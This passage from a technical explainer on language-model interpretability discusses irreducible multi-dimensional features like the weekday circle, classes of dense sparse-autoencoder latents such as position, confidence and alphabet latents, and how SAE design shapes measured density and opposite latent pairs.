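| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

They then intervened on Llama 3 and Mistral. At the token for the starting day, they moved the model's point on the circle to the position for another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. If the circle encodes the day, the model should now answer as if the prompt had named the other day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about that other day. They also placed the point at arbitrary positions in the plane and found that Mistral's answer followed the angle, which depends on both coordinates.

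The circle that came from clustering SAE latents worked too. The measure of success was the model's raw score for the old answer minus its raw score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's circle gave −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the weekday prompts gave −2.58. When the same two circles were applied at layer 6, the SAE's gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03, meaning the two answers scored about the same. This is some evidence that the SAE had found a structure in the model and not just a pattern in one set of prompts.

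These experiments show that the circle carries the starting day, but not how the model adds to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this instead of turning the point halfway around the circle, even though it has the circles at the tokens for days and months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14 (or, unexpectedly, 114) and never a month.

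The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A circle for the answer appears reliably only several layers later. In this model, an irreducible representation therefore feeds a computation that splits into recognisable steps. However, Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, the step that includes the wrap-around and so makes calendar arithmetic different from a plain sum. They also caution that other models may work differently, so Mistral might still rotate its circle.

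*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to patterns in text, which would explain why models have one even if they don't need it for arithmetic. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed vector. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, with the month circle as one case. This explanation fits GPT-2, which has all three circles but did no better than guessing on the month prompts and barely better on the weekday ones.

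### Irreducible features can be rare, simple or both

The weekday circle is irreducible to a good approximation, but it is active on only a small share of ordinary text and is among the better understood structures in language models. An irreducible feature is therefore not necessarily dense or impossible to explain.

Token position is always active, and it counts as irreducible only because it is a single number, which can't be divided into two groups of coordinates. The same is true of every one-dimensional feature, however simple, so the term "irreducible" is informative only for features with two or more dimensions.

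A single quantity can also take up several dimensions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied how Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, so a linear readout can pick out individual decades as well as tell early from late. Moving the model's activations along this curve changed the release year it gave when asked, so the model uses the curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a similar curve for a count, which many sparse latents jointly cover. The coordinates of such a curve all depend on the same underlying number, so they are far from independent, and the feature will tend to count as multi-dimensional and irreducible even though it represents only one quantity.

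Two independent variables with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions cause a different difficulty. Suppose x and y both have mean 0 and variance 1, and a model stores them at right angles. They are separable, so the test correctly finds that the plane is reducible. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (x − y)/√2

The covariance of u and v is half the variance of x minus half the variance of y, which is zero. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so u and v are independent, as x and y are. The same holds at every other angle of rotation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes the whole rotation group as compatible with the observed distribution. An analyst who establishes that the plane holds two independent variables therefore still cannot tell from the distribution which two the model uses.

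Other distributions do not have this symmetry. If x and y are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, u reaches its maximum only when both equal 1, which forces v to be 0. So u and v are dependent, unlike x and y, and this distinguishes the original axes. Forré proves that when there are as many variables as dimensions, no noise, and at most one Gaussian variable, the data determine the variables except for their order, scale and offset.

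If x varies more than y, only one pair of perpendicular axes is independent, but it is the right pair only if the model stores x and y at right angles. Unequal variances therefore don't always resolve the ambiguity, which is a particular concern for always-active variables. A variable that is zero on most tokens is far from Gaussian, which helps researchers identify its direction. They may have no such clue for a quantity that varies smoothly on every token, and would then have to change one candidate variable at a time and observe the effect on the output.

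### Other ways to define a multi-dimensional feature

Engels and colleagues name the lack of interventions in their definition as a limitation. They also considered an alternative based on a set of prompts, in which a subspace of the activation vector qualifies if copying its contents from one prompt to another always gives the first prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular parts such that running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. This is close to the additivity test for functions. They preferred the statistical version because it lets them search a model without choosing a task first. But the Gaussian example shows a drawback of that choice, and the Llama results show that the structure of a representation can be a poor guide to the computation that uses it.

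In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah replied to an early version of the work. He thought people had confused two claims under the term "linear representation". The first is that every feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considered the second much more important, and a weekday circle can be consistent with it. In this view, each point on the circle defines a direction, and the whole feature is a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged.

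This makes it harder to justify calling the circle one feature instead of seven. Olah suggested that continuity would be evidence for one feature, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested something similar with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. Seven separate features would explain that pattern only if the model were blending them.

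Researchers also disagree about values that exclude one another. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activation space into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent as possible, and merge two subspaces if they share too much information. They expect each subspace to hold a group of features that never occur together, such as the possible identities of the previous token. They treat each group as one variable with many values and compare such groups to Engels and colleagues' irreducible features. But if each value had its own perpendicular direction, the mixture condition would break up the group, just as it does the breeds of dog.

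The better approach depends on what the analyst wants to describe. "The previous token" is a single variable with a value on almost every token, while "the previous token is *the*" is a much rarer feature. Huang and Hahn's grouping has some experimental support. In five tests on GPT-2 small, they changed one piece of information in the input and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for subspaces in random directions, on a scale where higher means more concentrated.

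Bhalla and colleagues use a broader definition. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a small number of *manifolds*, which are smooth shapes such as lines, circles and curved sheets. An ordinary one-dimensional feature is the special case where the manifold is a ray. Unlike Engels and colleagues, they do not require each shape to be irreducible, so two independent circles could count as two manifolds or as one doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. The definition suits curved features but does not determine how to divide a representation into separate features. Bhalla and colleagues present it as a model to reason with and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

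Some newer methods build multi-dimensional units into the dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes blocks of several directions and limits the number of active blocks instead of active latents. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a similar design, in which a whole circle of colours can be active as one unit. Such a method could describe a weekday token with one active block where an ordinary SAE needs several latents, although the model's activation vector is the same in both cases.

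## Which always-active variables have been found in language models

The weekday circle matters on few tokens. Researchers looking for quantities that have a value on every token have mostly started from dense latents and checked what each one tracks. In the broadest attempt, Sun and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They took one public SAE per layer, each with about 16,000 latents, and wrote an automatic test for each of six kinds of dense latent.

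| Kind of latent | What it seems to follow | Test | Where it is common | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 | All layers for the text, before layer 10 for paragraphs and sentences | Correlation |
| Null space | Uncertainty about the next token, for a few latents | Over a fifth of the reading direction lies where the output matrix has almost no effect | Last layers | Intervention, for a few latents |
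| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character | Last layer | The latent's weights |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Prediction score (AUC) above 0.75 | First few layers | Correlation |
| First principal component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Throughout | Similarity of directions |
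| Context-binding | A topic of the current text | Over 75% of changes in the output go the expected way | Middle layers | Intervention |

A correlation shows only that a latent and a property of the text vary together. An intervention, in which researchers change the activation vector and observe the model's output, can show that the model uses a direction. The cutoffs are judgement calls. When a few latents passed two tests, Sun and colleagues put each in the class whose test they trusted more. They trusted the test for distance from the start of the text most and the test for the principal component least.

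### Position in the text

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. For each dense latent, they measured how far the activation vector at each token extends along the latent's writing direction. They then calculated the rank correlation between this length and the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop. They used the activation vector instead of the latent's own value because the direction might still encode position when the latent is below its threshold and therefore zero.

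For each kind of distance, a small group of latents had correlations well above the rest. The cutoff of 0.4 is still modest, because at that correlation one ranking accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other (0.4² = 0.16). A latent just above the cutoff could therefore mostly follow something else. With about five million tokens, such a correlation is not plausibly due to chance, but it could come from the structure of ordinary text. Paragraphs usually end with a full stop, for example, so a latent that correlates with either sentence or paragraph boundaries tends to correlate with both. The researchers found sentence and paragraph latents hard to tell apart, and they suspect that some latents blend the two.

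When the researchers added newlines that did not mark new paragraphs, a paragraph latent in layer 5 kept its usual pattern, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character. This is evidence about what sets the latent's value, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it. Sun and colleagues ran no intervention to test that, but they argue plausibly that a model has to take account of how long a sentence already is to predict a full stop well.

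### Confidence in the next token

The evidence for confidence is stronger because researchers have intervened on it in several models. The mechanism depends on the last steps of a language model's computation. After the final layer, the model normalises the activation vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, also called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

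pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores gives 73% and 27%. The same token is still more likely, but the model is less confident. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one token has a probability of 100% and grows as the probabilities even out. Here it rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

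A layer can halve all the scores through the normalisation step by writing a large amount along a direction that the output matrix ignores. This doesn't directly change any score, but it makes the vector longer, which raises the scale that normalisation divides by, so all the scores shrink together.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-2 Small has and uses directions that its output matrix maps almost to zero. The researchers ranked 768 perpendicular directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and found that the amplification drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen. They call these directions the effective null space. The matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so there is no obvious reason for it to suppress any direction.

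Earlier work had found neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 models that have large output weights but little effect on the score of any particular token. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably useful in some other way. Stolfo and colleagues found that these *entropy neurons* write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons work through normalisation. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, first letting the normalisation scale adjust and then freezing it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons it made a large difference, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They also found similar neurons in six other models, including Llama 2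 7B.

When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally makes the model less confident. This slightly increases the error when the top prediction is right, but prevents a very large error when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. The same study found other neurons that adjust confidence by moving the predictions towards or away from how often each token appears in the training text.

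In the SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their reading direction along the ten directions with the weakest effect on the scores. Three quarters of these latents were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE.

The researchers then held the activation vector constant along some of these latents' writing directions and measured the output's entropy. Some directions had a much larger effect than those of 50 random latents, and latent 14325 stood out from the rest. Removing its direction made the model more confident, but most of this change disappeared when the researchers froze the normalisation scale, as the 2024 mechanism predicts. The latent also has a partner that writes in the opposite direction, and their combined value closely follows the output's entropy from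 token to token.

Other latents in the null space had almost no effect on entropy, so not all latents in this class are confidence latents. Sun and colleagues speculate that some may be connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention almost regardless of their content.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism differently. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the variable normalisation scale with a constant, one layer at a time. If entropy neurons work only through that scale, they should have no effect in the resulting models. As expected, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values raised the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the altered model. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of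 2.53, compared with 2.86 before the change.

Fine-tuning alone, with normalisation left in place, had already weakened the neurons considerably. Baroni and colleagues also think the overconfidence is too large to be caused only by the loss of these neurons.

Chatbots often differ in confidence from the base models they come from, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that both have largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights, so the difference must come from something else. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling entropy neurons changed whether a model answered from its prompt or from facts learned in training, and did so more often than disabling random sets of neurons. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor cannot change which token scores highest, so if the models in that study always chose their top token, the neurons must do something besides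 regulating confidence.

### The next token's first letter

Sun and colleagues identified alphabet latents without using any text, by multiplying each latent's writing direction by the output matrix. The result shows how the latent would change the score of every token in the vocabulary. For 114 latents in layer 25, at least 90 of the 100 most raised or 100 most lowered tokens began with the same character. Of these latents, 21 were dense, or 20% of the dense latents in that layer. One of them affects tokens that begin with R, such as "_RI" and "getR", and is active on 16% of tokens. Other alphabet latents are narrower, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens.

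The weights show how such a latent changes the scores when it is active, but they don't show which inputs activate it. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so the R latent must often be active when the next word begins with something else. It may make small corrections to the scores of a large group of tokens, and is unlikely to be a simple detector of words that begin with R.

### Meaningful words

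In the first few layers, many dense latents depend on the type of word. Sun and colleagues measured how well each part-of-speech label predicts whether a latent is active, using 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word is labeled. Their score, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no label, it is the average of the share of active tokens that have the label and the share of inactive tokens that lack it.

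No single part of speech predicted the latents well enough, so the researchers merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words". This class predicted many dense latents with an AUC of about 0.8. The researchers chose it after seeing how the narrower labels performed, so a test on new text would make the result more convincing. The label also fits only roughly. In one pair of opposite latents from layer 2, the first is active on words with a lot of meaning, and the second is active on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which belong to the merged class.

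### The direction of greatest variance

Sun and colleagues consistently saw one pair of opposite dense latents aligned with the first principal component, the single direction in which activation vectors vary most. The other dense latents had little to do with this component. The pair persisted when the researchers changed the size or sparsity of the dictionary, but they could not say what it represents. Their fuller study only partly supports an early abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), which reported that dense latents align with the directions of greatest variance. One might expect such alignment because an SAE has to reproduce activation vectors accurately.

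Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, have since suggested that this direction comes from extremely large values that early layers write into a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. These values help create attention sinks, and they are so large that they determine the direction of greatest variance. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, this direction accounts for 78% of the variance. Two latents aligned with it appeared in every SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on that layer, so they are unlikely to be an accident of training.

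Even so, the direction may not carry an always-active variable, because variance is very sensitive to extreme values. A quantity that equals 100 on one token in 100 and zero on the rest has a variance of 99, while one that switches evenly between 1 and −1 has a variance of only 1, although it is informative on every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so in that model the direction mostly marks the first token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7%.

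Delisle and Tan also show that some ablation results are misleading. In several models, an SAE represents the main direction with dozens of latents, each of which also points partly in other directions, and these other parts normally cancel. When they removed one such latent, the model's predictions became much worse, but 88% to 100% of the damage occurred because the other parts no longer cancelled, not because of any loss along the main direction. A latent can therefore look important because of how the SAE divides up a signal. The entropy experiment on Gemma avoids this problem because it removed a direction from the model's own activation vector, not a latent from an SAE's copy.

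To fix this, they remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the activation vector by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models they tested. The SAE no longer uses latents to represent a number that the analyst can calculate directly.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for long stretches of text, and their meaning seems to change from one text to the next. In one article, a latent from layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite partner was active on passages about the search for a buyer. In another article, one of the two was active on passages about healthcare and the other on passages about a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these *context-binding* latents. They suggest that such a pair might store the active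 topic, much as a register in a computer holds whatever a program currently needs.

To test this, they gave Gemma 2 2B the beginning of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active. They let the model continue the text three times, once normally and once with the activation vector pushed towards each of the two latents. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled, or whether this was unclear. They counted how often a change in the verdict went in the direction of the push. If the push had no effect, about half of the changes from one topic to the other should go in that direction. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went in the direction of the push.

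For the 11 best pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example phrases came from the same text and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This would be expected if a latent has no fixed topic. But a continuation shares names and vocabulary with the text before it, so phrases from the same text should be easier to match for almost any latent. Running the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents would show how much of the gap is due to this overlap. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the directions could also represent something general and abstract, hard to put into words.

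*Priors in Time* (2025) models each activation vector as the sum of a predictable part, which depends on earlier tokens and changes slowly, and a new part, which is sparse. This would account for the long stretches, since a latent that stays active for a whole paragraph would belong to the predictable part. The model explains the latent's density but not why its meaning varies between texts.

If the register interpretation is correct, these latents are the closest of the six classes to an always-active variable with an interaction. The same push leads towards casinos in one text and healthcare in another, so its effect depends on the earlier tokens and cannot be reproduced by adding one term for the direction and another for the context. The computation might still split into simple steps, such as storing a pointer and later looking up what it points to, but nobody has yet traced how the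 model does it.

### The densest features in a much larger dictionary

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic inspected the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million. The dictionary belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers found a plausible interpretation for six of the ten. The densest feature is active on content words, and others are active on newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and places where a sentence or clause might end.

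Training could have split the content-word feature into separate latents for names, verbs and technical terms, a pattern called feature splitting, but the broad feature survived. Because of such survival, the researchers suspected that all ten features have an interpretable role. It does suggest that the features help reproduce the model's computation, but a useful feature can still be a mixture. The six interpretations are also based only on where the features are active, not on interventions. Only the content-word feature had a clear counterpart among the dense latents known from Gemma.

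### Variables that need a value and labels that are merely common

A latent for content words and a latent for position can have the same density for different reasons. The density of the variable itself, which is one minus the share of tokens with its most common value, distinguishes the two cases. It is close to 1 for position and for the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is almost never the same on two tokens unless they have the same preceding text. For a yes-or-no label it is at most 0.5, because the more common answer covers at least half of the tokens. "Is this a content word?" is therefore a common label, not an always-active variable, and the same is true of the labels for commas and newlines.

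A less obvious case is the first letter of the next token, which is a single variable with many possible values. The label "the next token begins with R" is rare, but nearly every next token has a first letter. If the most common letter began 15% of tokens, the variable's density would be 0.85. The alphabet latents may therefore be pieces of an always-active variable that the SAE split by letter. Similarly, Anthropic's features for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and places where it might end could be two halves of one variable, the probability that the sentence ends there, which also has a value on every token.

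A quantity can always have a value without the model always storing it. For example, every language model's output has an entropy, even if the model has no entropy neurons. Confidence qualifies as a variable inside Gemma 2 2B because a direction tracks the entropy across tokens and removing that direction changes the entropy. For position, the Gemma study provides only the first kind of evidence, a direction that tracks it across tokens.

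### The dense latents that remain unexplained

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. Their coverage is probably best in layer 25, where 40% of the dense latents are null-space latents and 20% are alphabet latents. If few latents belong to both classes, about 60% of that layer's dense latents have a label, so the share across the other layers combined must be below half. The 60% figure overstates how many are explained, since it includes null-space latents that have almost no effect on entropy and no other known function.

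Some of the remaining latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, as the researchers suspect. Others may be hard to interpret because the SAE found the right subspace but the wrong directions within it. An earlier abstract from the same project, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that SAEs trained from different random starting points cover the same dense subspace with different individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., June 2026) found the same pattern among unstable SAE latents in general. This makes pure noise less likely, because noise would not produce the same subspace each time. It does not show that the subspace has a readable meaning, and the unstable latents individually had little effect on the model.

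The list of classes is probably incomplete too. The earlier abstract mentioned dense latents for numeric data, but the later taxonomy has no class for them, and it is based mainly on one model with one dictionary per layer. Since mid-2025, researchers have made more progress in explaining confidence and the first principal component than in finding new classes, and no one appears to have published an updated count. The unexplained share also can't be used to estimate how much of the model is non-decomposable, because none of the six tests measured whether the computation behind a latent splits into parts.

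## How the choice of directions changes measured density

A latent's density depends on the direction it reads and on which value along that direction counts as zero. SAE training, rather than the language model, determines both. Depending on these choices, the same activation vectors could give either two latents that are each active half the time or one that is always active. This may explain some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues could not.

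### Where zero lies

Suppose a model stores a quantity v along a unit vector d, and v varies evenly between −1 and 1 from token to token. A latent in a standard SAE can't be negative, so one latent that writes along d covers only the values above zero. The SAE needs another latent that writes along −d:

f₁ = max(v, 0)

f₂ = max(−v, 0)

v·d = f₁·d + f₂·(−d)

Each latent is active on half of the tokens, and the two together add 1 to L0.

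The SAE could instead put zero at the bottom of the range. If its fixed offset c contains −d, a single latent f = v + 1 is enough, because (v + 1)·d − d = v·d. This latent is active on practically every token, and L0 is again 1. Zero can also lie somewhere in between:

| Value of v that counts as zero | Density of each latent | Latents above 10% | L0 | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
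| 0 | 50% and 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 90% and 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An L1 penalty adds up the last column, so an SAE with that penalty does best with zero in the middle. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the optimum for any data that lie along a single line. When the penalty is small, the best zero point is the median, with half of the tokens on either side. Moving zero up a little brings it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it by the same amount, so the total distance is smallest when the two groups are the same size. The optimum never needs more than two latents, even if a few tokens have extreme values.

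If a variable has its lowest value on more than half of all tokens, as an ordinary sparse feature does, that value is its median. Nothing lies below the median, so the variable needs only one latent. A variable that is active on more than half of the tokens gets a pair of opposite latents.

Just past that boundary, minimizing average total activity can increase L0. Suppose a feature is absent on 40% of tokens and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the rest. The median is 1/6, so at the optimum one latent is active on the half of tokens above 1/6 and its partner on the half below, including every token where the feature is absent. Compared with a single latent at a density of 60%, average total activity falls from 0.30 to 0.28, but L0 rises from 0.6 to 1.

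According to this theory, no latent for such a variable should be active on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell notes that this matches the dense latents that Sun and colleagues describe, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The match is looser than it seems, because the Gemma SAEs use a JumpReLU design, which penalises the number of active latents rather than their total activity. Some earlier studies of designs without an L1 penalty also found latents active on more than 50% of tokens.

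A penalty on L0 alone is the same in all three rows of the table, as long as the SAE reproduces v exactly. If the SAE may leave out values within 0.1 of zero, L0 falls to 0.90 with zero in the middle of the range, where 10% of tokens are that close, and to 0.95 with zero at the end, where only 5% are. This penalty is therefore lowest when zero is where values are most crowded, which for a bell-shaped distribution is also the median.

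The fixed offset gives some evidence about which value of a quantity real SAEs represent as zero. Sun and colleagues and the earlier abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found dense latents that lie unusually close to the line of the offset vector. The offset needs a component along a direction if the corresponding quantity's typical value in the model's own activation vector is far from zero, which isn't the case for a sparse feature because it is absent on most tokens. The alignment therefore suggests that at least some dense latents measure departures from a nonzero typical value.

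### Opposite pairs

The calculation predicts that dense latents should come in pairs with opposite directions, and they do. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here e is the direction a latent reads, d is the direction it writes, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so a latent scores 0.9 if its read and write directions each have a similarity of about −0.95 with those of its best partner. Two near-copies of one latent would also score highly, but the researchers checked that scores close to 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1.

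The antipodality score rose strongly with density, and most latents with a density above 0.3 scored more than 0.9. The same trend appeared in a TopK SAE for GPT-2, a TopK SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and a JumpReLU SAE for one of its middle layers. The alphabet latents, which raise or lower the logits of next tokens with a given first letter, are a partial exception, since their scores vary widely. The densest alphabet latents the study lists are active on only 11% to 16% of tokens.

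*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that paired latents are never active together. This is nearly automatic, because if one latent is active when e·x is above a positive threshold and the other when −e·x is, no x can activate both. The observation confirms that the pairs are close to exact opposites, but it's hardly independent evidence that they represent one quantity.

Opposite directions could also represent two unrelated features, as they did for some pairs of sparse features in the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*. But two independent features that are each active on 30% of tokens would both be active on 9% of tokens, where they would partly cancel. A pair of very dense opposite directions is therefore more likely to represent a single signed quantity, or two mutually exclusive labels, such as content words and function words.

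If the pairs exist only because latents can't be negative, they should disappear when latents may have either sign. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed an SAE that allows this by keeping the K entries with the largest absolute values. In their example, one latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They argue that the usual designs split such contrasts into redundant pieces, and report that their SAE reconstructs more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across four language models. Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, reports that the dense pairs disappear in SAEs with this design.

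Allowing latents to take negative values affects which ones count as dense. Suppose a quantity is positive on 6% of tokens, negative on another 6%, and zero otherwise. A standard SAE represents it with two latents at 6% density, both below the usual 10% threshold. An SAE with signed latents needs only one, which has a density of 12% and counts as dense. The quantity contributes 0.12 to L0 in both designs, but their counts of dense latents are not comparable.

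### How a blend of sparse variables becomes dense

A latent can also be dense because its direction picks up many sparse variables at once. Suppose it reads a weighted sum of k independent variables, each active on a share p of tokens. The sum is zero only when all of them are inactive (apart from chance cancellations), so its density is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Variables in the blend | Each active on 1% of tokens | Each active on 5% of tokens |
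|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A blend of ten variables, each active on 5% of tokens, is non-zero on 40% of tokens, and a blend of twenty is non-zero on 64%, although no variable in the model is active on more than 5%. Even if each variable were active on only one token in 1,300, a blend of about 140 of them would pass the 10% threshold.

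The latent's threshold can hide much of this. Suppose ten variables, each active 5% of the time, contribute equally, and the latent becomes active only when at least two are present. Its density is then 8.6% instead of 40%, and it no longer counts as dense.

Blends of variables can also form opposite pairs. If half of the ten variables have positive weights and half negative, and their strengths vary from token to token, the sum is positive on about 20% of tokens and negative on about another 20%. An SAE would need two opposite latents to represent this direction. A high antipodality score therefore shows that two latents share a line, but not that the line represents a single variable.

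Training an SAE for sparsity should discourage blends like these. Ten separate latents for the ten variables add 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to L0. Ten different blends can cover the same ten dimensions, but each is non-zero on 40% of tokens, so they add 4. The separate latents therefore represent the same information with an eighth as many active latents per token, on average.

The pressure is weaker when K, the number of latents an SAE may use per token, is large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) notes that an SAE could learn the K directions in which activation vectors vary most and use all of them on every token. This becomes competitive as K approaches the number of entries in the activation vector. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, and its SAEs began to have many dense latents at around K = 256. At K = 512 they had far more, and the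 latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable. In this range at least, much of the density seems to come from the loose limit on activity rather than from variables in the model.

The effect of mixing is one-sided. If two independent variables vary continuously and are never exactly zero, any weighted sum of them is also non-zero on almost every token. A rotation can make sparse variables look dense, but it can't make these variables look sparse. High density along one set of directions is therefore compatible with either kind of variable. Finding a set of directions with low density would show that the variables can be described sparsely, at least by that SAE. (The finer division of one variable into many narrow latents is a separate way to lower density.)

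### Why the subspace recurs and the latents do not

Random differences between training runs give some evidence about how well an SAE can identify directions. In *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the dense latents differed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned (all linear combinations of their directions) stayed the same.

A two-variable example shows why this would happen with variables that really are dense. Suppose a model stores independent variables x and y along perpendicular axes. The example compares latents along those two axes with latents along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

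| Variables | L0 with latents along x and y | L0 with latents along the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Each active on 5% of tokens | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| Each non-zero on every token | 2 | 2 |

When the variables are sparse, the coordinate along each rotated axis is non-zero whenever either variable is, so the rotation almost doubles L0. This keeps the latents aligned with the correct axes. When both variables are always non-zero, L0 is the same with or without the rotation, and the axes the SAE learns can depend on its random initialization.

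An L1 penalty can favour the wrong axes. If x and y vary evenly between −1 and 1, the average total activity is 1.00 for latents along the true axes and 0.94 for latents along the rotated ones. Dorrell proves a related result for features that are never both off at once. If the model stores two such features along closely aligned directions, an SAE with an L1 penalty can reduce its loss by changing both latents, so training won't converge to the original pair. Sparse independent features do not have this problem.

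Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may learn a basis that "spans *but does not align with*" the true dense variables, because dense latents are active together so often that mixtures of the true directions reproduce the activation vector just as well. Anthropic researchers similarly suggested that the dense features they couldn't interpret in their own work might cover part of a subspace that makes sense only as a whole. A label for a single dense latent could then be wrong even if the subspace carries real information.

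We would thus expect dense variables to produce a stable subspace with unstable latents, but sparse variables can produce the same pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial 32-dimensional data made from 100 features, with eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different starting points recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A latent for one of the features in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

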